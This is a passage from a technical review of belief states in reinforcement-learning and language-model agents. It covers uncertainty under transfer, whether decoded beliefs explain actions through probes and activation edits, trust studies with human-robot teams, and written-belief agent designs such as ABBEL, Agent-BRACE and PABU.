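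LEEP's 2021 tests used four games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. Compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, LEEP had clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies did worse than taking their maximum.

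These results support taking uncertainty about the environment into account, but they don't show that an agent needs a belief, because LEEP doesn't keep one. Its theory covers policies without memory, which can randomise under uncertainty but cannot learn from a failed attempt. A person could read disagreement among the four policies as a sign of uncertainty, but it would not show what the agent was uncertain about. Ghosh and colleagues describe four samples as a crude approximation.

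Later work on ensembles has moved further from beliefs. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ensemble combines several networks that learn to imitate the same trained agent. In a maze called Four Rooms, an ensemble of ten networks generalised better than a single network, and more varied training data also helped. When the training data came from extra exploration, which added about 12% more experience, the ensemble did significantly better than the agent it had imitated.

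### Replacing a sensor or a filter

Engineers often replace part of a machine and don't want to retrain the rest. If beliefs are composable, as Gupta and colleagues claim, engineers could keep the same policy after the change.

The Tiger problem shows how this could work. Suppose a policy trained with 70% accurate hearing learned to open a door once its belief reaches 0.967, which takes a lead of four. An engineer then installs better hearing and sets the accuracy in the belief update to 80%. A lead of two now gives a belief of 0.94 and a lead of three gives 0.985, so the unchanged policy opens at a lead of three, which is optimal. A policy that counted sounds would still wait for a lead of four and earn 0.5 less. Keeping the belief threshold does not always work, however. In the earlier example, a threshold learned at 80% made the agent wait too long at 70%.

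A neural network policy could also struggle with beliefs that did not occur in its training. At 70% accuracy, it would have been trained on only a few beliefs about the likelier door, namely 0.50, 0.70, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97. The better hearing produces 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985 instead. The network would probably handle values in between, but when a belief consists of thousands of particles instead of one number, it is harder to tell whether a new one lies between those used in training.

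Gupta and colleagues used the same filter in all their experiments, so they did not test replacing it. Their set networks remove one obstacle to replacing it, because they accept any number of particles in any order. A policy that received the particles as one long list would work only with a fixed number.

This benefit depends more directly on readability than the other kinds of transfer do. An engineer can build a new filter to output the probability that the tiger is on the left, because everyone knows what that number should be. The code in Kuo and colleagues' agents has no meaning outside the agent that learned it, so an engineer replacing the encoder would have to train a new one to reproduce the old one's code, which would require the original agent or a translator for its code.

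### When the belief is confidently wrong

The main objection to relying on beliefs for transfer is that the agent's prior or model is most likely to be wrong on a new task. Suppose an agent assumes its microphone is 70% accurate, but the microphone breaks and each sound is equally likely to come from either side. One side's lead over the other then drifts at random and reaches four after 16 sounds on average. At that point the agent reports a probability of 0.97 and opens a door, but its actual chance of being right is 0.5. Its expected total reward is −61, compared with −45 for opening a door at once.

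A wrong assumption about change can be just as harmful. Suppose an agent hears the tiger on the correct side 80% of the time and assumes that the tiger stays put, when it actually changes sides with probability 0.1 before each sound. After ten sounds from the left, the agent gives a probability of 0.999999 that the tiger is on the left, but with the correct model this probability never exceeds about 0.964. If the tiger then moves, the agent needs ten sounds from the right to return to even odds. With the correct model, it would need only two to consider the right side more likely.

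Giving the policy an explicit uncertainty estimate does not keep its confidence calibrated when conditions change. When Xiao tested agents with more noise than in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.025 to 0.160 for the agent with explicit uncertainty, and from 0.024 to 0.164 for an ordinary recurrent agent.

One reply is to include the model itself in the belief. An agent that gives equal prior probability to 70% and 80% accuracy must infer both where the tiger is and how accurate its hearing is. After three sounds from the left, it gives a probability of 0.96 that the tiger is on the left and 0.58 that its hearing is 80% accurate. If it instead hears five sounds from the left and two from the right, left still leads by three, but the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45 because more of the sounds disagree. The belief is now larger, since the lead alone no longer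 determines it. The agent also still can't infer an accuracy that isn't on its list. If its microphone were broken, for example, 70% and 80% would both be wrong, but it would still divide all its probability between them.

Another approach is to plan for the worst case. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) looks for a single policy that does well under every model in a set, without assuming how probable each model is. If listening in the Tiger problem could be either 70% or 80% accurate, such a policy would wait for a lead of four rather than three. This would raise its expected return in the worst case, 70% accuracy, from −4.43 to −2.94, but lower its expected return at 80% accuracy by 0.5. To test generalisation, the paper computes a policy from ten models and measures its worst return over a larger set that includes unseen models.

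Both approaches are less developed for sensors than for movement. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists methods that allow for uncertain transition probabilities, but finds that they have not yet been comprehensively extended to rewards and observation probabilities, such as the accuracy of an agent's hearing.

A readable belief at least lets an engineer catch the error. At a belief of 0.97 with an assumed accuracy of 70%, the next sound should agree with the belief 69% of the time. The engineer could have the agent listen once more whenever it reached that belief. If only half of these extra sounds agreed over a few hundred games, the model would have to be wrong. The same check works on a learned code if its decoder predicts observations, but not on a black-box agent that outputs only actions. The check also takes many games, and the agent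 with the broken microphone would have met the tiger in half of them.

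## Does reading an agent's belief explain its decision?

When an agent opens the tiger's door, an investigator who can read its belief knows how likely the agent thought it was that the tiger was there. An explanation must also identify what produced the action and support correct predictions of what the agent would have done under other conditions. "It opened the right-hand door because it was 98% sure that the tiger was on the left" implies that the agent would have kept listening if it had been only 80% sure. If it would have opened the door anyway, the explanation is wrong, even if the agent was in fact 98% sure.

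### One wrong door, three diagnoses

Like the agent in the earlier example, three hypothetical agents open the tiger's door in a game with a single opening and 80% hearing accuracy.

- The unlucky agent had a lead of three sounds and a belief of 0.98, so it chose correctly.
- The hasty agent had heard one sound and had a correct belief of 0.80, at which opening a door was worth −12 and listening again 4.5.
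- The miscounting agent had also heard one sound, but a fault in its memory counted the sound three times, so its belief was 0.98 instead of 0.80.

The hasty agent and the miscounting agent both open a door after one sound, so an engineer can tell them apart only by reading their beliefs. If the engineer repairs the counting fault, the miscounting agent will wait for a lead of three. The hasty agent has no counting fault, so the engineer would have to retrain its policy to change its behaviour.

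Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, turn this distinction into a measurement. Write $Q(s,a)$ for how much the agent values action $a$ when the hidden state is $s$, and $a_t$ for the action it took. Compared with an agent that knew the hidden state, it loses $R + I$ on average, where

$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[Q(s,a_t)]$$

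$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[Q(s,a)]$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is the loss from choosing badly given the belief. $I$ is the loss from not knowing the hidden state, which no choice could have avoided. An agent that knew where the tiger was would earn 10. The hasty agent's action was worth −12, which is 22 less. Of that loss, 16.5 came from its choice ($R$) and 5.5 from its uncertainty ($I$).

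The result depends on which belief goes into the formula:

| Agent | $R$ under the agent's own belief | $R$ under the correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Miscounting | 0 | 16.5 |

The miscounting agent acted correctly given its belief, so an investigator who can read only that belief would conclude that the agent was unlucky. To find the counting error, the investigator also needs a record of the sounds and a way to compute what the agent should have believed.

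### Why the belief is never the whole explanation

The numbers above depend on knowing what the agent wants. If the penalty for meeting the tiger had been small enough, the hasty agent's choice would have been sensible. The designer of a reinforcement learning agent knows the reward, although the agent may have learned to value something else. An investigator has to infer a language model's values from its behaviour.

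Okcu and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model with public weights. The model moved through a 9-by-9 text grid where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, they decoded its beliefs with probes and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer values that would explain its choices. The inferred values predicted 45% of held-out actions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it had to answer at once. Guessing among the four moves would give 25%, so $R$ depends on an unreliable estimate of the model's values, particularly without reasoning.

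With reasoning, $R$ fell from 0.47 to 0.27, and the total loss fell less, from 0.68 to 0.58. The decoded belief became vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought actions into line with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs. That may be right, but the model could see the whole grid, so some of the vagueness probably comes from the probe. A vague belief can also lower $R$ by itself, because if the agent might be in any of a dozen places, no single move looks much better than the rest.

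Knowing an agent's belief and values can still be too little to predict its decision, because the agent may also have a habit that affects its choice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games with two actions, labelled A and B, against an opponent with a hidden strategy. When A was the best reply to the decoded belief, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers rearranged the labels. Someone who knew the model's belief and the payoffs, but not this habit, would often have predicted the wrong action.

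### When a belief counts as the reason for an action

A belief that we read from an agent can count as the reason for its action only if the belief's content is in the agent, the policy uses that content, and changing it changes the action in the way the explanation predicts.

A probe can violate the first condition by computing the belief itself instead of reading it from the model, as the reservoir effect shows. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training an equally simple predictor directly on the game information in the prompt. The predictor stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type, which the probes could read from the models, so the models must have computed at least part of that information. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, because that is roughly a count of past moves, which the probe may have been counting itself.

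The information behind a decision can also lie outside the agent. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a T-shaped maze in which a cue at the start shows which end holds the reward. One agent solves it by remembering the cue. Another walks to a different position depending on the cue and later uses that position to decide which way to turn. Because both agents succeed, watching them does not reveal this difference, but an experimenter can expose it by moving them partway through, which makes the agent that relies on its position go the wrong way.

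For the second condition, we can compare a probe on a black-box network with a policy that receives only a belief code. If the probe outputs 0.80, the memory state contains enough information for that probe to compute 0.80. But the policy may not use this information, so the $D_o$ test replaces the memory state and measures the outputs.

If the policy receives only the code, the past can influence its choice only through the code, so any two histories with the same code lead to the same action probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder make this one of the axioms that define their kind of agent. But the guarantee applies to the code, and a person reads a translation of it. Kuo and colleagues' Tiger agents, for example, use a code of four numbers for a belief that needs one. The code could also hold other facts, such as how long the game has lasted, and the policy could respond to those. The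 design also doesn't guarantee that the policy responds to the belief at all, since a policy that always listened, whatever the code, would satisfy the axiom.

In *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Lanier, Xu and colleagues train one network to predict named quantities, such as a cart's position and speed, from images, and the policy acts on these predictions. If the cart crashes, an engineer can check whether the prediction or the decision was at fault. The designer can also pass the policy a few unlabelled numbers trained on reward alone, but Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, since the policy may be acting on them. On six standard control tasks, the extra numbers typically added little, and the version without them usually learned from less experience than agents trained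 directly on images. However, the predictions are single best guesses. A best guess of "tiger on the left" is the same whether its probability is 0.80 or 0.98, so an engineer could not tell the hasty agent from the unlucky one with this design.

Testing the third condition requires an experiment. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reasons that if a network trained on poker holds a belief about the hidden cards, editing that belief should shift its actions in predictable ways. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a stricter test, because an edit might push the model towards an output without creating a state that the model would normally use. It changes one hidden bit of a state that the model is tracking, gives the model another move, and checks whether the model updates the edited state by the rules of the task.

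In the Tiger problem, we could change the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.80 to 0.20, then play a sound from the left. The belief should rise to 0.50, and the agent should keep listening. We would have no reason to expect this result if the edit had only pushed the agent towards the left-hand door.

### Rewriting beliefs inside a network

The clearest success comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which probes found what looked like a plan in the memory of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers wrote the probes' vectors into that memory, the agent formed a worse plan and carried it out, which is the kind of result the third condition requires. We should expect a looser connection between beliefs and actions, because a belief influences actions only through the policy's values, while a plan is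 already about what to do.

Sobotka and colleagues tested beliefs by adding the direction that a probe had found to a model's activations, to make it "believe" in a different opponent strategy, a stronger opposing card or a different secret word. They also recorded the model's action probabilities when the changed fact was actually true. They counted an edit as successful if it moved the model's probabilities closer to those, which would happen half the time by chance.

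In the two-action games, edits succeeded in around 70% of trials. In a three-player poker game, the rate for gpt-oss-20b was about 50%. The rate was also near chance in a word game with a hidden impostor, but the readout there was cruder and had not decoded the secret word well either.

In the same study, the best reply to a model's decoded belief about its opponent had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 two-action games. For Llama 3.1 70B, switching to that reply would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. It seems the models contained accurate information about their opponents but did not use it to choose their actions.

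I would be careful with that conclusion, though a simple calculation is enough to show why.

 

The payoffs in these games were random numbers between 0 and 10. If they are independent of each other, then in half of all games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample game, for example, B pays at least 7.9 and A at most 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare two payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Such games probably weaken the steering test too, since a good player's action in them shouldn't depend on the belief. The probe may also have worked out the opponent's strategy itself by counting, rather than reading a belief the model had formed. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the information was available to the model either way, and that acting on it would have earned higher payoffs. This supports the claim that the models played badly,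 but not the claim that they formed a belief and then ignored it. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in two-action games but reopened with three actions.

Other edits of language models have mostly failed unless they replaced a great deal at once. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the best move, and copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the predicted action in 456 runs, while copying all layers always did. In a control where both grids had the same best move, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the copying itself did not disrupt the prediction.

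Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at the end of the model's reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying the whole stretch of up to 12 tokens from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. These edits targeted the choice of action, not a belief about the grid, so they are only indirect evidence on whether beliefs explain decisions.

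A belief may still affect the decision even if editing it does not change the action. The model may keep the same information in several layers, so changing one copy leaves the others in place. Copying every layer avoids this problem, but it replaces so much that an experimenter learns little about which part changed the action. If a policy receives only a belief code, an experimenter can change the one input through which the past affects the decision.

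Researchers can also change an agent's belief by supplying evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases from a simulated household in which a language-model agent ignored something it had just observed, such as a knife on the table. They measured its belief by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the scores it gave to the two answers. Before acting, the agent favored neither answer. After acting, but before seeing the result, it held a strong and wrong belief, and the observation hardly changed it. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the agent's text, the measured belief became correct and the agent succeeded more often. A wrong belief therefore seems to have been the main fault in these cases, although the added text may also have helped in other ways, such as by drawing attention to the object the agent needed.

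### What people gain from an explanation

An explanation may be faithful to the agent and still not help the person reading it. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations from a simulated robot that planned with a POMDP. The robot scouted buildings for chemicals and gunmen and told a human teammate whether each one was safe. The teammate then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

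One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, and was right about 80% of the time according to Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*. (The original paper puts its errors at 16.7%.) Some robots added their confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", which is simply the probability in the robot's belief. Others listed what their three sensors had detected, and the rest gave no explanation. The analysis covered 140 people, each of whom worked with one robot for three missions. With the faulty robot, the averages were:

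| Outcome | Confidence | Sensor readings | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Followed the robot's advice | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |

The gain in correct decisions is the most persuasive result. Always following the faulty robot would have led to the right decision 80 to 83% of the time. People given either explanation did better than that, while people given none did worse, so those with an explanation must have recognized some of the bad advice. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up a suspicious conversation, and the conflict between the two sensors lowered the robot's confidence. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any outcome.

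Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in the perfect robot, which scored 6.18 with confidence explanations, although the faulty robot was no more reliable than before. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people trusted it more because it had become more useful to them. Understanding is harder to judge because the study only asked people whether they understood how the robot decided. Those who saw confidence figures said they did, but the figures contained nothing about the robot's workings, so these people could not have known that its camera was broken. People could have learned this from the sensor readings, which led to about equally good decisions, so they did not need to see the belief itself to benefit.

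An explanation can also raise people's understanding without helping them decide. In a companion paper with partly the same participants, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), one robot reported only what its chemical sensor and camera detected. If the camera was unreliable, a report of "no gunmen" didn't help people decide what to do. With the faulty robot, people rated their understanding at 4.46, higher than without an explanation, but their trust (4.28) and share of correct decisions (74%) were about the same as without one.

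Some of the trust may have come from people's own success. The robot's readings and advice followed a fixed script, so people with the same robot could get different results only through their own decisions. When Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023, they found that people who decided correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after controlling for the type of explanation and how often people followed the robot's advice. An increase of ten percentage points in correct decisions was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale.

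A more recent trial tested understanding directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of an agent failing to make coffee, or making it inefficiently, in a simple game world. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. The agent produced these pictures with a world model trained to run backwards, from a desired outcome to the situation before it.

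Participants had to choose what had gone wrong from 16 combinations of object and change. Those with the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the 33 people without them. The gap appeared in all four scenarios, though in the hardest, where the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, even people with the pictures were right only 27% of the time. People with the pictures also reported more satisfaction and a lower mental workload, and took about as long as those without. They trusted the system more too, which is a little odd given that they had just watched it struggle four times.

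The trial is good evidence that an explanation drawn from an agent's own model can help people find the cause of a failure. It is weaker evidence that readable beliefs help, because the pictures showed a world in which the agent would have acted differently and contained no probabilities. Singh and colleagues deliberately overtrained their agents so that small changes would confuse them. Participants made no decisions of their own, so the trial did not measure whether the pictures would improve people's decisions. Neither this trial nor the robot study tested whether people could predict what the agent would do in a new situation, which a correct explanation should make possible.

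## Do language-model agents act on the beliefs they state?

An agent built on a language model can write its beliefs in plain words, so people can read them without a probe or a translator. It might write that a key is in the kitchen or the hall. This stated belief helps explain what the agent does next if it searches one of those rooms, but not if it immediately reports that the key is in the kitchen.

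### Transcripts and written beliefs

Language-model agents write software, search the web and play text games, and they usually see only the results of their own actions. A long task is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In Wordle, for example, the hidden state includes the secret word, an action is a guess, and an observation is the feedback on each letter.

Most of these agents keep no separate belief. Before each action, the model rereads the whole transcript of past actions and observations and works out the situation again. The transcript keeps every detail, but it also keeps growing. If each step adds 200 tokens (pieces of words), the model reads about 255,000 tokens in total over 50 steps, and the useful facts become harder to find among the old details. The model may also respond to irrelevant differences in order, length or formatting, which is why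 Chattopadhayay and Halder hide the transcript from their model.

Alternatively, the agent can write down a belief, update it at each turn and act on it. Chattopadhayay and Halder use a program outside the model to update the belief, but that program needs the transition and observation probabilities. Nobody has these for most text-based tasks, so the language model has to update the belief itself.

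### A belief as the only memory

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) makes a written belief the agent's only memory. It calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model receives its old belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the task instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. After a few guesses in Wordle, the belief might be that the third letter is A, that there is an R somewhere else, and that S and T are ruled out.

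Without further training, replacing the transcript with a written belief usually worked less well than keeping the transcript. Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, all among the strongest models in early 2025, on five tasks that included Wordle, Twenty Questions and customer service. Success on a task fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. Where the drop was large, models that wrote beliefs but also kept the transcript generally did better, so the harm came from losing the transcript rather than from writing the belief.

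The beliefs left out facts or contained mistakes. In Mastermind, where the player has to find a four-digit code, a model might wrongly assume that no digit appears twice. Some models also invented past events. An agent that has only its belief carries such an error forward until an observation contradicts it, while an agent with the transcript can check what happened.

The beliefs weren't always compact either. By step 20, they were on average 21% to 52% as long as the transcript, depending on the model. But in Twenty Questions, Gemini copied every answer word for word, and its beliefs became longer than the transcript.

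Lidayan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and graded its beliefs directly. One task was a three-character version of Wordle, in which a program can list the characters still possible in each position. A belief scored 1 if it matched this list exactly and 0 otherwise. After training, agents with the full transcript made 9.7 wrong guesses per game. Agents with a written belief made 10.8 when they learned from the game's outcome alone, and 9.0 when they also learned from the grades. They also needed 60% less memory than agents with the transcript. With only three training runs each, the small lead in guesses is uncertain, and a larger model's two versions tied at 8.3.

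This grade covers only part of the belief. Suppose the agent learns that the code contains a 7, but not in the first position. A separate list for each position can show that the first character isn't 7, but not that there must be a 7 in the second or third position. The same kind of information was lost in the stamping machine example, where two separate probabilities did not show that defects occur together.

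In one programming task, the agent asks a simulated user questions before it writes a function. No program can compute the correct belief for this task, so Lidayan and colleagues graded each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it. Agents trained this way passed 47.9% of the tests, compared with 45.5% without grading and 51.9% with the full transcript. This kind of grade rewards keeping details whether or not they matter, the same weakness that Gupta and colleagues found in reconstruction pretraining.

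### Claims with degrees of certainty

A written summary often records only the most likely state of the world. To preserve uncertainty, *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its belief as a list of short claims, each labelled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One language model updates the list, and a second chooses the action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation.

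The first model began by imitating examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini. Both models then trained with reinforcement learning. The acting model earned a reward for completing the task. The belief model's reward also depended on a third language model, which judged whether its claims were consistent with the observations and the true state of the game.

Singh and colleagues trained the agents on one type of text adventure and tested them on three. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the agents succeeded in 72.8% of games, while the best agents trained by reinforcement learning on the full transcript succeeded in 58.3%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%. On cooking tasks, however, the larger model did better with the transcript (75.5% against 69.0%).

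Part of the gain came from help that the transcript agents did not get. When Singh and colleagues removed the imitation stage and the list of topics that a belief had to cover, the larger model's success rate fell to 69.3%, below that of the transcript agent. The labels also seem to matter. With only "confirmed" and "unknown", the success rate was 68.3% for the smaller model and 65.3% for the larger one. Agents whose belief model only wrote summaries, without training, had success rates of 39.4% and 45.3%.

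The labels were not very accurate as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted each label to a probability and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. That is still worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by calling every claim "possible", at a probability of 0.5, although they describe it as better than chance. The conversion may partly explain the poor scores because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero. An agent that honestly answers "unknown" about whether a door is locked therefore gets the worst possible score if it is locked.

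Preserving alternatives matters most when a wrong conclusion would stop the agent from gathering evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service time out. If the agent records that the service has failed, it stops trying and never learns that the service was only busy. The paper's memory system keeps both explanations, each with a confidence score. New evidence of strength $\Delta$ raises a score $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, so two pieces of evidence, each of strength 0.7, give a score of 0.91. When the researchers planted false memories, this system corrected nearly twice as many as one that stored single conclusions.

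Liao and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The formula also treats every observation as independent evidence, so five timeouts in one minute would push the score for "failed" to its upper limit of 0.99, even if a single brief overload had caused all five.

### Keeping track of progress

In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the agent's belief consists of the user's request, a description of the stage the agent has reached (such as "find the milk"), the actions it has already tried at this stage, the actions available to it, and any observations it decided to save. The belief contains no probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues say it is not a distribution over hidden states. It includes past attempts because an agent that knew only its stage could keep repeating an action that had failed.

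The agent learns by imitating recorded successes. A language model first marks the necessary actions in each recorded run and describes the stage each one completes. Where the recorded agent took a useless action, the training example shows the next useful one instead.

Across eight sets of tasks, the agent succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the best agent trained on the same recordings with full transcripts. But most of the improvement may have come from replacing useless actions in the training examples. In a test on household tasks with a small model, an agent that learned from the original actions and kept the transcript succeeded 48.5% of the time. Replacing the useless actions raised this to 84.5%. Then replacing the transcript with the belief raised it to 90.0% and halved the number of tokens the agent had to read.

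The table compares the three methods with the best agents trained on full transcripts. The tasks differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and task | What the agent keeps | How training shapes the belief | Full transcript | Written belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBEL, three-character code | Free text | Grades from a program | 9.7 wrong guesses | 9.0 wrong guesses |
| ABBEL, programming | Free text | Grades for reconstructing observations | 51.9% of tests passed | 47.9% of tests passed |
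| Agent-BRACE, text games, 3B model | Claims with certainty labels | Imitation, a judge and task success | 58.3% | 72.8% |
| Agent-BRACE, text games, 4B model | Claims with certainty labels | Imitation, a judge and task success | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| PABU, eight sets of tasks | Stage, actions and saved observations | Imitation of labelled successes | 65.4% | 81.0% |

In ABBEL, the past can affect the next action only through the written belief. This is almost true of Agent-BRACE, where the acting model also sees the latest observation. Neither design guarantees that the model acts sensibly on what it reads, and the same is true of a policy that receives only a belief code.

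### Beliefs that resist new observations

An agent may also fail to update its belief to match what it has just seen. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues called this belief inertia and found it in the 100 household cases described earlier.

Wang and colleagues correct the scores from their yes-or-no questions, because the wording of some questions makes one answer more likely whatever the situation. They subtract the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", then subtract the same difference measured without the transcript. Suppose the question is whether there is a knife on the table, and the difference is −1.5 with the transcript and −0.5 without it. The measured belief is then −1.0, which leans towards "no". If there is a knife, the belief is wrong.

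The wrong belief appeared after the action but before its result, so the agent seems to have guessed what the action would reveal and kept that guess. Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so the measurements show what happens in such failures but not how common they are.

In the proposed remedy, the agent first writes what it expects its last action to have done, then compares this with the actual observation, and finally writes an updated belief that replaces the transcript. If the agent expected an empty table but the observation includes a knife, the comparison should make the conflict hard to miss.

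DeepSeek V3.2, which was given the method only as instructions, improved its success rate by about 3 percentage points on average. Smaller models trained to follow the three steps gained about 10 points, and one of them rose from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar science tasks. Extra thinking time does not explain the gain, at least on the household tasks. DeepSeek succeeded on those 46.3% of the time when Wang and colleagues told it to reflect repeatedly, and 49.8% of the time with the three steps, which used fewer tokens.

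It is less clear that the comparison with an expectation works as intended. In the method's formula, the model already has the new observation when it writes what it expected, so the expectation may not be a real prediction. Wang and colleagues also repeated their yes-or-no questions and found that the beliefs were now correct. That is weaker evidence than the success rates, since a model that has just written that there is a knife on the table will naturally say yes when asked about it.

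### Scoring an action against the exact belief

An agent can also write a correct belief and then act against it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, from November 2026, studies this failure and uses a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs to train agents to avoid it.

In one of its tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent can lift a cup to look, or end the game by naming one. Suppose it has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty. The red cylinder is then equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Before it acts, the agent writes a belief line listing the answers it considers possible, which here should be cups 2 and 4. It should then lift one of them, but untrained models often guessed instead.

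The simulator can compute the correct belief because it has the rules of the game. It lists every place the cylinder could be, with the starting probability of each, and applies Bayes' rule after each observation. Observations in these tasks contain no noise, so each update only removes the places that the observation rules out and rescales the remaining probabilities.

A program called the teacher then uses this exact belief $b$ to value each possible action. It values an answer by its chance of being right, and a lift by the average value of the beliefs it could lead to, with a small penalty for each step. The teacher turns these values into probabilities $\pi^*(u \mid b)$, strongly favouring the best actions, and the agent's reward for choosing action $u$ is

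$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b)$$

With two cups left, lifting either scores 0 and naming either scores −7.42. On this scale, the teacher is about 1,700 times less likely to name a particular cup than to lift it. The score for naming cup 4 is the same whether or not the cylinder is there.

Other rewards depend on luck. A reward for the final answer gives a correct guess full marks. A judge that is given the cylinder's location, like the one in Agent-BRACE, would score the claim "cup 4" above the correct "cups 2 and 4" whenever cup 4 was right. Over enough games, a reward for the final answer should still favour lifting, since guessing between two cups fails half the time. But the signal is noisy, and the agent learns nothing from a group of games that it loses in the same way. After 50 updates with one such method, between 19% and 53% of the groups gave no signal. With the exact belief, the figure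 was about 2% for two models and 14% for the third.

Training compares several turns that the agent writes from the same situation. Suppose it writes four turns, two that lift a cup and two that name one. Each turn's weight is proportional to its reward minus the average reward of the other three. That gives 4.95 for each turn that lifts a cup and −4.95 for each that names one, so lifting becomes more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the belief line, but each update changes the probability of the whole turn, so training also affects what the agent writes in that line.

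The agent loses more than 7 points for naming a cup too early, but only about 0.2 for a wasted step in one of the grid games. The training therefore mainly teaches it to wait.

### What changed after training

The researchers trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on unseen versions of the training games, on picture puzzles that the agent sees through a small moving window, and on search tasks in simulated kitchens. The models were not trained on the puzzles or kitchens, and the simulator provides no exact belief for the kitchens. The evidence counted as sufficient once one answer had a probability of at least 0.95 or, in the kitchens, once the agent had seen everything the task required.

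The models' prompt included an instruction to wait until the evidence identified the answer. Before training, they still answered on 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their belief line listed several answers, depending on the model and the test. After training, they answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

| | Training games | Picture puzzles | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
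| Answers with sufficient evidence, before training | 8% of episodes | 0.4% | 36% |
| Answers with sufficient evidence, after training | 51% | 12% | 74% |

The "before" figures are for the same models without a belief line. Across the nine combinations of model and test, accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Asking untrained models for a belief line raised it by 3.8 points, and two standard methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered it slightly. Training with a judge that knew the answer raised it by 7.9 points.

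The agents improved because they gathered more evidence before answering. In the cups task and two similar ones, untrained models took fewer than one step on average before they answered, and trained models took about three, close to the teacher's 2.5. Training did not make each step more informative. Given the same amount of evidence, trained models were no more accurate than untrained ones, and in the training games they were less accurate.

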